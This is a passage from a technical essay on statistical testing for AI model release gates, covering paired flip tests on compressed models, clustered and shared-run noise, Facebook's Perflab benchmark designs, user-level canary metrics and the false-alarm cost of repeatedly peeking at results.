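Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the exact test on four open models: the Instruct and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and Mistral Small 3.1. They used six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in all. For the 70B model, they left out the 5,000 maths questions because a mismatch in reading its answers put even the original model's score near zero.

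They began with four changes to the 8B Instruct model's set-up that in theory should not degrade it. The plain repeat flipped 1.3% of the scores, running the model on one chip instead of eight flipped 2.4%, moving to an older type of chip flipped 2.7%, and switching to another serving program flipped 2.8%. The tests flagged none of the four, and the smallest p-value was 0.56. But four passes are weak evidence of a low false-rejection rate. A rule that wrongly rejected 15% of unchanged models would still pass all four in about half of such trials if the comparisons were independent, and these were not, because they shared the same baseline run.

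The flips were also spread very unevenly across benchmarks. In the plain repeat, 328 of the 331 flips came from the maths benchmark, which had a flip rate of 6.6%, and four of the other five benchmarks had none. Maths answers involve long written solutions, so one changed token has more chance to alter the result. An average flip rate across benchmarks would be badly wrong for nearly every check in this suite.

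The team then compared each original model with compressed versions, most of which store some of the model's numbers with fewer bits. They flagged a version if any of three tests, described below, gave a p-value under 5%.

| Model | Compressed version | Score drop (points) | Answers flipped | Lowest p-value | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | under 0.0001 | yes |
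| Llama 8B Instruct | 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.013 | yes |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 8-bit weights and activations | 0.02 | 7.5% | 0.20 | no |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.28 | no |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 8-bit floating point, dynamic | 0.05 | 7.6% | 0.40 | no |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | under 0.0001 | yes |
| Llama 70B Instruct | 4-bit weights | 39.46 | 53.1% | under 0.0001 | yes |
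| Llama 70B Instruct | 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | under 0.0001 | yes |
| Llama 70B Instruct | 8-bit floating point, dynamic | 0.20 | 3.2% | 0.061 | no |
| Llama 70B Instruct | 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | yes |
| Mistral Small | 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 10.6% | under 0.0001 | yes |
| Mistral Small | 8-bit floating point, dynamic | 0.09 | 6.8% | 0.31 | no |
| Llama 8B base | half the weights removed, then retrained | 2.59 | 21.0% | under 0.0001 | yes |

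The 39-point drop seems to come from a bug in the serving software, since the same compressed model did much better in another program. A gate should catch a drop like that whatever its cause.

Two rows show that the number of flips doesn't measure damage. The 8B model in 8-bit floating point lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106. With the 8-bit attention cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far, it lost 1,241 and gained 1,042. The flip rates are nearly equal, but only the second version got worse. A rule that blocks flip rates of 5% or more would have rejected both versions, while one that blocks accuracy drops of more than two points would have passed both.

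At the invented lab's threshold of 0.1%, six of the eight flagged versions would still fail. The 70B model with the 8-bit cache and the 8B model with 8-bit weights would pass.

Since only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that rarely flip. They ran the 8B model ten times at a low temperature on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Without those questions, the benchmark still contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. The paper's count of the remaining questions doesn't match its count of those removed, so these shares may be slightly off. The shorter benchmark suits someone comparing many compressed versions of one model. It is riskier for a release gate, because the discarded questions include those the incumbent always gets right, which is where a candidate that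 has lost a whole skill would fail.

### Combining several benchmarks

A lab can check each benchmark separately, giving each a share of the false-rejection budget, or combine the benchmarks into one check. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine them.

- **Pooled test:** add up b and c over all benchmarks and run the exact test once. It works best when a candidate gets slightly worse everywhere.
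- **Max-drop test:** find the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its noise, then simulate how large the worst drop would be if every flip were a coin toss. It works best when the damage is in one place.
- **Fisher's method:** calculate a p-value for each benchmark, add up their logarithms and multiply by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a known distribution (chi-squared, with two degrees of freedom per benchmark). In their simulations its power fell between that of the other two.

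The final rule rejects a version if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the rule can raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time, though the true rate is usually lower because the tests share the same data.

The result for the 8B model with 8-bit weights may be a false alarm. Its pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two tests gave p-values near 0.013, largely because the model lost 17 correct answers and gained four on one science benchmark of 1,192 questions. That could be real damage in one subject. But the study included about ten comparisons with little or no real change, so one false alarm would not be surprising with a rule this loose.

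The lab can avoid the problem by choosing one test before it sees the data, or by dividing the threshold by three, which would give each test a threshold of about 0.03% and keep the combined check within its 0.1% share.

### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping, for Anthropic models. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

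When a benchmark has m questions per group and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with maths problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The correlation was about 0.74 for problems from the same template and typically 0.03 for software tasks from the same code repository.

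These figures describe the score of a single model. In a paired comparison, much of the effect cancels because a hard passage is hard for both versions. If the two versions are identical and their answers vary independently, the exact test needs no correction. However, a different but equally good candidate may handle some passages better and others worse. Its gains and losses then cluster by passage, and a few passages that happen to suit it poorly can look like a general decline.

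Suppose the lab's 6,000 questions come in groups of ten, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error rises from 0.41 points to 0.56. If the lab keeps its cut-off of 1.3 points, the check will reject an equally good candidate 1.2% of the time instead of 0.1%. With 20 independent checks, the gate's false-rejection rate would be about 22% instead of 2%. An A/A test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it compares identical models, and neither is truly better or worse on any group of questions.

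To apply Miller's remedy, the lab subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total and sums the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by N gives the clustered standard error. The lab can instead use a bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing the data many times, but it has to redraw whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise redraws each question together with all its paraphrases, because several wordings of one question aren't independent.

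Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's tests, a bootstrap interval that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With a single repository it never did, because there were no others to draw. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary intervals to match, so that they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. A lab that keeps the question-by-question results of past releases could do the same, but it should estimate ρ from the differences between versions, not from the scores.

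### Small benchmarks and graded scores

Most error bars rely on the normal approximation, which needs plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these error bars are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Suppose a candidate loses nine answers and gains none on a 100-question benchmark. Miller's paired formula with the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.0009, so the lab's check would block the release. The exact p-value is 1/2⁹, or 0.002, so the candidate should pass.

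For the exact test, the number of flips matters more than the number of questions. With fewer than ten flips, the p-value can't fall below 0.1%, even if the candidate lost every one. A 500-question benchmark with the 1.3% flip rate of a plain repeat will have about six or seven flips. A check on it would have no false rejections, but it would also miss any regression too small to add several more flips.

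The binomial test also requires answers that are either right or wrong. For graded scores, such as a mark between 0 and 1 for a summary, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. The software randomly swaps or keeps the two versions' scores on each question, then recalculates the average drop across all questions. It repeats this m times and counts the number of shuffles, k, in which the drop is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). If questions come in groups, the software should swap or keep all the scores in a group together.

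Turning graded scores into passes and fails discards information. On a benchmark that grades answers by their overlap with reference texts, the 8B model with 4-bit weights dropped from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. When the team counted every score above one half as a pass and used the binomial test, the p-value was 0.042, and the model would have passed under the lab's threshold.

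The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can get. With 500 shuffles, it can't fall below 1/501 (about 0.2%), so a check with a 0.1% threshold would never reject anything. Kübler and colleagues used 100,000 shuffles.

### Several answers to each question

Asking each question several times reduces answer noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of a single model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because question noise remains.

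Repeated answers help more in paired comparisons of similar models, since pairing has already removed most of the question noise. Wang estimates that for two typical models at about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a 164-question coding test, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing or repeats. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and adding enough repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4. For the invented lab, five answers per question from each version would reduce the standard error of the difference between identical models from 0.41 points to 0.18, but would take five times as much compute.

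Repeated answers to the same question should not count as separate questions. Suppose a candidate loses 33 answers and gains 27, for a p-value of 0.26. If the lab repeated the benchmark ten times at temperature zero and got the same answers each time, counting every repeat separately would give 330 losses and 270 gains, and the p-value would fall to 0.008 without any new information. The lab should instead average the scores for each question, then run the permutation test on the averages. Kübler and colleagues did this with 24 answers per question for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. A plain repeat scored 0.47 points higher and passed. A version limited to a quarter of the usual context length scored 7 points lower, and the test flagged it.

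### Agent tasks

Agents are noisier than models that answer a question in one step, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three coding models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two sets of supporting software and at two temperatures, and ran each configuration ten times. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

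One of these agents solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which implies that about 22% of the tasks change outcome from one run to the other. Wang's rule of thumb gives 23%. A gate that ran this benchmark once on the current agent and once on its replacement, and blocked any drop of one point or more, would reject an identical replacement about a third of the time.

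Other work on agents separates noise from real differences using the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) groups runs by task, and more attempts at each task reduce only the variance within tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups runs by agent configuration, so a value near zero means that the gaps between configurations are no larger than repeated runs of one configuration would produce. Combining raw scores from easy and hard tasks inflates the correlation, because differences in difficulty look like differences between configurations.

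A standard deviation calculated from ten scores is typically off by about 24%. Question-level results give a much better estimate. If the lab runs its 6,000 questions twice on the incumbent and counts about 600 flips, it can estimate the standard error of the score difference to within about 2%. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, the estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual answers. But the question-level method assumes that each answer varies independently, so it misses noise that affects a whole run at once, such as a fault on one server.

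## Noise shared by servers, judges and users

The exact test assumes that flips are independent, like separate coin tosses. In practice, an overloaded server can push hundreds of answers the same way at once, and so can a judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) that is lenient in one session. A test that doesn't account for this shared noise rejects unchanged models far more often than its threshold implies.

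### A half-point shift in every run

Suppose each run of the invented lab's benchmark has its own random shift, with a standard deviation of half a point. In a run with a shift of −0.5, the model gets about 30 fewer of the 6,000 questions right. The candidate's run and the incumbent's run have separate shifts, which add 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 to the variance of the score difference. The flips add another 0.41² = 0.17. The true standard deviation is therefore √0.67, or 0.82 points, twice what the exact test assumes.

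The check still blocks any drop of more than about 1.3 points. That cut-off should be 3.1 standard deviations from zero but is now only about 1.5, so the check rejects an identical model about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%. With 50 updates a year, this check alone would cause about three false rejections annually, while the lab allows only one across all 20 checks.

Adding questions makes the problem worse because it reduces the noise from flips, which lowers the test's cut-off, while the shifts stay the same size.

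| Questions per run | Cut-off used by the test (points) | True standard deviation (points) | Rejects an identical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.5 | 1.08 | 1% |
| 6,000 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 6% |
| 24,000 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 20% |
| 600,000 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 43% |

With unlimited questions the rate would reach 50%, because the check would reject whichever identical copy happened to get the worse shift.

In a single comparison, a one-point drop caused by a bad run looks the same as a real one-point decline. To detect the shift, the lab has to run the whole benchmark several times on one model and compare the spread of the scores with the spread that flips alone would produce. Here flips alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.29 points, and the shifts raise it to 0.58. With ten runs, the excess would be statistically significant at the 5% level about 90% of the time.

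Not every benchmark has a shared shift. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. So 37.4% had mixed results, which implies that between 15% and 20% of tasks change outcome from one run to the next. If tasks vary independently, the run scores should have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.5, which ten runs are too few to distinguish from 1.4.

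### Facebook's Perflab

Engineers who test website speed met the same problem earlier. *Design and Analysis of Benchmarking Experiments for Distributed Internet Services* (Bakshy and Frachtenberg, 2015) describes Perflab, a Facebook system that tested hundreds of code changes a day. Perflab reserves a set of servers, restarts them, clears their caches and replays a sample of past user requests on the old and new code. It then restarts the servers, swaps the two versions between them and replays the requests again.

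They model each measurement, such as the processor time for one request, as a sum of separate random effects:

measurement = μ + α(request) + β(server) + γ(request, batch) + η(server, batch) + ε.

Here μ is the average for that version of the code, a batch is the period between two restarts, and ε is the noise left in each measurement. The effects γ and η change at every restart but stay fixed within a batch, much like the lab's run shift. One source of these effects is the just-in-time compiler, which may compile and cache different parts of the code each time.

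For Facebook's busiest type of request, most of the variation came from the requests themselves, because some users have far more friends and posts to process. The standard deviations were 1.02 for α, 0.12 for β, 0.10 for γ, 0.08 for η and 0.13 for ε, on a scale where the overall standard deviation is about 1.

This makes repeating a request almost useless for estimating average speed. The intraclass correlation ρ between repeats of the same request was between 0.8 and 0.97 for nearly all the main request types. As with grouped benchmark questions, running each request T times multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect, 1 + (T − 1)ρ, compared with the same number of independent measurements. With ρ = 0.9 and T = 30, the design effect is about 27, so 30 measurements of one request are about as informative as 1.1 independent ones.

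The formula also explains the lab's 6% error rate. The run shift gives any two answers in the same run a correlation of only 0.0005, too small to notice by reading them. But with 6,000 answers in a run, the design effect is 1 + 5,999 × 0.0005, or about 4, so the standard error doubles.

Whether a group effect counts as noise depends on what the engineer wants to estimate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses coding benchmarks with five runs per problem and a median intraclass correlation of 0.744. For predicting performance on other problems, the correct intervals were 2.05 times as wide as those that treated all runs as independent, close to the 1.99 that the design effect predicts. For estimating performance on the same problems, the intervals that assumed independence were 1.96 times as wide as they should have been, because they counted lasting differences in difficulty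 between problems as noise.

### Four ways to assign servers and requests

Bakshy and Frachtenberg compare four designs. R is the number of requests, H the number of servers and T the number of repetitions. The variance column gives half the variance of the measured difference when the two versions are identical.

| Design | How it runs | Half the variance | Standard error in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
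| Unbalanced | Each server runs one version, and the versions get different requests | (σα² + σγ²)/R + 2(σβ² + ση²)/H + σε²/RT | 0.10 |
| Request-balanced | Each server runs one version, and both versions get the same requests | σγ²/R + 2(σβ² + ση²)/H + σε²/RT | 0.07 |
| Server-balanced | Each server runs both versions in turn, on different requests | (σα² + σγ²)/R + ση²/H + σε²/RT | 0.07 |
| Fully balanced | Each server runs both versions in turn, on the same requests | σγ²/R + ση²/H + σε²/RT | 0.03 |

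Using the same requests for both versions cancels α, and using the same servers cancels β. The fully balanced design cancels both, and its standard error is less than a third of the unbalanced design's. It needs two batches, so it takes longer, and it works only if the engineers can record and replay requests.

Even this design leaves the restart effect η. On 16 servers, η alone gives a standard error of 0.028, so it accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.03. Reducing that error would take more servers or more restarts, since more requests would barely help.

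### Choosing what to redraw

The engineers also need a standard error that matches the design. They estimate it with a bootstrap, whose accuracy depends on whether it resamples single measurements, whole requests or whole servers. Bakshy and Frachtenberg tried all three in 10,000 simulated A/A tests per design. A correct method would find a difference 5% of the time.

| Design | Redraws measurements | Redraws requests | Redraws servers |
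|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 17.8% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Request-balanced | 10.8% | 71.6% | 0.8% |
| Server-balanced | 6.8% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Fully balanced | 0.0% | 46.8% | 4.8% |

Redrawing requests leaves the set of servers unchanged, so it misses the noise that servers add. In the fully balanced design, it estimated a standard error of 0.01 when the true value was 0.03.

Redrawing single measurements in the fully balanced design caused no false alarms, but only because it broke up the pairs. This put the large differences between requests back into the estimate, which was 0.07. A gate that used this method would appear to work perfectly in A/A tests but miss many real regressions.

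Redrawing servers worked well in three of the designs. It was too cautious in the request-balanced design, but redrawing pairs of servers that had handled the same requests corrected this and gave 5.7%.

They then ran 256 A/A tests in production, with identical copies of Facebook's website code and the fully balanced design. A bootstrap that resampled requests gave false-positive rates above 20% on each of the ten busiest request types. A bootstrap that resampled servers gave rates consistent with 5% on seven types and slightly lower rates on the other three. With 256 tests, any observed rate from about 2% to 8% is consistent with a true rate of 5%, so the tests could have missed small deviations from 5%. Facebook adopted the fully balanced design and the server bootstrap for all of Perflab's production tests.

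### Serving software and tool environments

In an AI benchmark, the score for each answer similarly depends on the model version, the question, the serving setup, the tools available to the model, the judge, the day and noise specific to that answer. Comparing two versions on the same questions cancels the effect of question difficulty. The effects of the serving setup, tools, judge and day cancel only if they are the same for both versions.

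The serving software can have a large effect on a model's score. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested open models on six serving programs at temperature zero, with the same type of chip and one request at a time. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model that scored 61.9% on school maths problems with one program and 78.5% with another. Another small model varied by only 0.4 points on the same problems. The researchers attribute the gaps partly to default settings, which an engineer can correct, and partly to numerical differences.

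Twelve repeats on one serving program often gave exactly the same score. A lab that measured its noise this way would conclude that it had none, then see scores shift by several points when a release also changed the serving software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that changing the program typically produces a variance of 0.00074, or a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The standard deviation rises to 3.3 points with random sampling and to 4.4 when each program is left on its own default settings.

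Companies that rent a model may not know which set-up they are getting. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 hosted services that offer the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined quality measure and 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a maths contest. The AIME gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because the contest has only 30 problems. Even if the services were identical, the best of 19 scores would usually exceed the worst by almost four standard deviations, so noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 points per score would be enough to explain the gap.

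Agent benchmarks add a tool environment, usually a container, which is an isolated workspace with its own memory and processor limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The engineers ran one Claude model under six resource settings and changed nothing else. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's stated allowance, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, the infrastructure failure rate was 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

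Raising the limit to three times the stated allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but didn't clearly change the success rate, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, success rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, raising the memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points.

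A fixed difference in memory between the two versions would bias every comparison in the same direction. If the available memory instead varies with cluster load, it acts as a random shift that makes every demanding task in a run harder at the same time.

Time limits also make scores depend on speed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. At the normal limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) than with another. Extending the limits up to 32-fold closed most of that gap. A candidate tested while its servers are slow could therefore fail many tasks at once without having become less capable. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out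 of time.

The tasks can also change. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including 12 that depended on packages, web pages or other outside material that had changed since the benchmark's release. A lab that compares a candidate's new run with the incumbent's score from months earlier would blame the candidate for failures caused by these changes.

### Judges and days

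Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that at Airbnb the same judge's scores drift by about one percent between runs on the same data, while engineers look for real differences of one to three percent. The article doesn't define drift precisely. If it means that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of one point, the invented lab's check would reject an identical model about 12% of the time.

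About three-quarters of Airbnb's model-written reference answers also changed when the company generated them again from the same inputs. Airbnb now stores references and judge scores and reuses them when the inputs are identical. This makes comparisons repeatable, but stored scores can keep noise from showing up in an A/A test.

A lab can measure how much noise the judge adds by grading the same model answers several times. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) does this for agents that make programs run faster, though its judge is software that measures speed, not a language model. The variance from regrading was about a third of the variance between independent runs. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that ratio was 0.07 to 3.30, so the estimate is very imprecise.

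In some benchmarks, the judge contributes less of the noise. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that scores from five identical runs of a coding-agent benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Formal checks of whether the agent had finished the task accounted for 60.5% of the variance. Half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

Replacing the judge is riskier than rerunning the same one. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, at default settings to differences in how generously judges grade. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items, however many, does not remove the error caused by disagreement between judges. Using the same judge for both versions cancels out its general leniency but not a preference for one version's style.

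A lab that upgrades its judge should regrade the incumbent's answers before comparing them with the candidate's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new version of a judge can also rank the same answers in a different order, so subtracting a constant from the new judge's scores isn't always enough.

The evidence that scores depend on the time of day or week is mixed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They attribute 20% of the variance in the averaged scores to daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale. But they used only one problem and found no peak at exactly 24 hours. They infer the daily cycle from peaks at 21 and 31 hours, which could appear if a daily rhythm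 changes over the week.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a five-day test of GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable. Anthropic's engineers have noticed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, but they haven't measured the effect. A lab should therefore check for day effects in its own system instead of relying on a figure from another.

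### Users and messages in live traffic

A canary usually assigns each user to one version at random, but many of its metrics count messages. Messages from the same user are correlated, so treating each message as independent makes the standard error too small. The agent gate that raised a false alarm in 98% of its no-difference splits had this fault.

Suppose the lab's canary compares two groups of 10,000 users. Users send ten messages each on average, with a standard deviation of 20 because a few send hundreds. They flag 5% of the replies as bad, and flagging rates vary between users with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the lab treats the 100,000 messages in each group as independent, it calculates a standard error of 0.10 points for the difference between the groups. The correct figure is 0.18 points, so a check designed to reject an identical model 0.1% of the time would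 reject it about 5% of the time.

The correct figure comes from the delta method, a way to approximate the variance of a ratio. The flag rate r is the average number of flags per user divided by the average number of messages per user, and both averages depend on which users happen to be in the group. If a user sends M messages and flags Y of them, then

variance of r ≈ Var(Y − rM) / (n × M̄²),

where n is the number of users and M̄ is the average number of messages per user. The quantity Y − rM is how many more replies the user flagged than expected for someone who sent that many messages. The lab calculates it for every user, takes the variance across users, and adds the results for the two groups to get the variance of the difference.

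In this example Var(Y − rM) is 1.70, while the message-level formula implies 0.475, so the design effect is the ratio of the two, 3.6. Putting the average of ten messages per user into the simple formula would give only 1.5, because heavy users contribute so many of the messages. When groups differ in size, the formula should use the average of M² divided by the average of M, which here is 50.

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole users, keeping all of each chosen user's messages, and gives nearly the same answer without the formula. It also works for metrics that aren't simple ratios, such as 95th-percentile response time. Neither method is reliable if a handful of users send most of the messages.

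The lab could instead calculate a flag rate for each user and average those rates. This simplifies the statistics but changes the metric, because someone who sends one message counts as much as someone who sends 500. A fault that mainly affects heavy users would be harder to see.

Grouping by user still doesn't account for noise shared by requests on the same server. A canary often runs the candidate on a few servers of its own, as in Perflab's unbalanced design. In Perflab's simulations of that design, where each request represented a user, redrawing only the requests gave false positives 21.4% of the time.

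Suppose the lab's candidate runs on four servers, the incumbent runs on hundreds, and flag rates vary between servers with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A user-level test with a 0.1% threshold would reject a candidate identical to the incumbent about 0.8% of the time. With ten times as many users, it would reject that candidate about 13% of the time.

### Cancelling and averaging shared noise

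The easiest remedy is to run both versions under the same conditions. The lab can send each question to both versions within seconds of each other, use the same pool of servers, and mix the answers in one judging session without telling the judge which version wrote each one. If the hour of the run causes four-fifths of the variance in the lab's run shifts, running the versions together would cut false rejections from 6% to 0.7%.

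The order of the runs matters too. For *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues collected 2.3 million measurements of processor and memory speed on more than 1,700 servers. The order of the tests could bias a result by 50% or more, because one test can leave a machine's memory, settings or temperature in a different state for the next. They also reviewed the published code for 56 computer-systems papers and found none that ran its tests in random order. A gate can avoid this bias by resetting the environment between runs and randomizing which version goes first.

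A comparison can balance one shared source of noise and still be affected by another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) compared three coding agents on two models, with 52 runs for each combination. Every machine ran every combination, so a slow machine couldn't favour one of them. The next day they tested a larger model, which beat one of the earlier models by 7.1 standard errors. That standard error treats the runs as independent and can't account for any difference between the two days. Repeating both models on several days would have helped, but adding runs on the same two days wouldn't.

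If servers differ, the lab can swap the versions between them halfway through, as Perflab does. This cancels permanent differences between machines but not shifts that change with every restart, which the lab can only average out by starting more runs.

The lab can add runs without adding questions. The table compares four plans for the lab, each with its cut-off set to reject an identical model 0.1% of the time. It assumes the lab already knows the size of the run shifts.

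| Plan for each version | Answers | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Cut-off (points) | Catches a true two-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 6,000 questions | 6,000 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 26% |
| One run of 24,000 questions | 24,000 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 35% |
| Ten separate runs of 600 questions | 6,000 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 89% |
| Four runs of the same 6,000 questions | 24,000 | 0.41 | 1.3 | 96% |

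Splitting the benchmark into ten runs raises the power from 26% to 89% with the same total number of answers. This works only if each run has its own shift, so each run needs a new server, judge session or day, depending on where the shifts come from. Ten jobs started together on one machine may all have the same shift.

Restarting has a cost, so very small runs are wasteful. If starting a run costs as much as Q answers, the most efficient number of questions per run is

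√(Q × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same run. With the lab's ρ of 0.0005 and a start-up cost equal to 200 answers, that comes to about 630 questions.

The final test should use the run as its unit, so ten separate runs of 600 questions give the lab ten observations, each the score difference for one pair of runs. If the lab estimates the noise from those ten differences alone, a t-test at the 0.1% threshold requires an average drop of 4.3 standard errors instead of 3.1, and the chance of catching a two-point drop falls from 89% to about half. A permutation test needs at least ten pairs to reach the same threshold, because with nine the smallest possible p-value is 1/512, or about 0.2%.

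The lab can recover most of the lost power by using data from past releases. For each release, it subtracts the average difference from each of the ten individual differences, which removes any real gap between the versions and leaves the noise. Five releases are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 11%. The estimate is useful only while the servers, judge and tools stay the same, so the lab should measure the noise again whenever it changes one of them.

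## Gates that watch results as they arrive

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the engineers choose when to calculate it without looking at the results. The invented lab's canary doesn't meet that condition because its gate calculates new p-values every hour for 48 hours and rolls the candidate back the first time one falls below its threshold. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and people who run online experiments call the repeated checking "peeking". Peeking makes the gate reject unchanged models more often than the threshold implies, even if the lab has measured its noise perfectly.

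### Forty-eight hourly looks

Suppose a canary check uses a two-sided 5% threshold, so it flags a difference of about two standard errors or more in either direction. If each hourly test used only that hour's data, a model identical to the current one would fail at least one of the 48 tests with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. The actual probability is lower because each test also includes all the earlier data, so neighbouring p-values are usually close.

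The statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe studied overlapping tests of this kind in 1969. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) tabulates how often these tests find a difference between two equally good treatments.

| Looks, each at a 5% threshold | Chance of at least one false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
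| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

With 48 looks, the lab would therefore get a false result just under 32% of the time. About half of those would be apparent improvements, so a gate that rolls back only for apparent drops would reject an identical model about 16% of the time. Over 50 harmless updates, that one check would cause about eight rollbacks. The table assumes equal amounts of new data between looks, but Pocock notes that other schedules give broadly similar rates.

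A strict threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the check applied the lab's 0.1% threshold at every reading, it would reject an identical model about 1.1% of the time over the whole canary. That is more than half of the 2% the lab allows for all 20 checks together.

Checking results frequently raises the false positive rate even in a short test. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, considers a website where half the visitors buy something and a new logo has no effect on purchases. An experimenter who tests for significance after every visitor, and gives up after 150, will find a significant effect 26.1% of the time at a 5% threshold.

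In a longer simulation, Lindon and colleagues at Netflix generated 100 pairs of data streams, with both streams in a pair drawn from the same distribution. They tested each pair after every new observation, up to 5,000 per stream. At a 5% threshold, two standard tests designed for a single look at the data often found false differences: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in 64 pairs and the Mann-Whitney test in 57. A sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, found none. That is fewer than the five its threshold allows, because the test limits false alarms over an endless stream and these streams ended at 5,000 observations.

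### Live results at Optimizely and Netflix

Until January 2015, Optimizely's software for comparing versions of a website showed customers a continuously updated t-test result. A t-test is valid for one look at a sample size chosen in advance, but customers could check the result at any time and stop the experiment when they liked it. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reproduces a dashboard from a large commercial platform on which an A/A test rises above the 95% significance line.

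The company simulated millions of A/A tests with 5,000 visitors to estimate how often repeated looks produce a false result. *The story behind our Stats Engine* (Pekelis, 2015) reports that, at a 5% threshold, 57% of the tests showed a winner or loser at some point if the experimenter looked after every visitor. The share was 26% with a look every 500 visitors and 20% with a look every 1,000. The last two figures are close to Pocock's for 20 and 10 looks, which would be the right comparison if each version of the page had 5,000 visitors.

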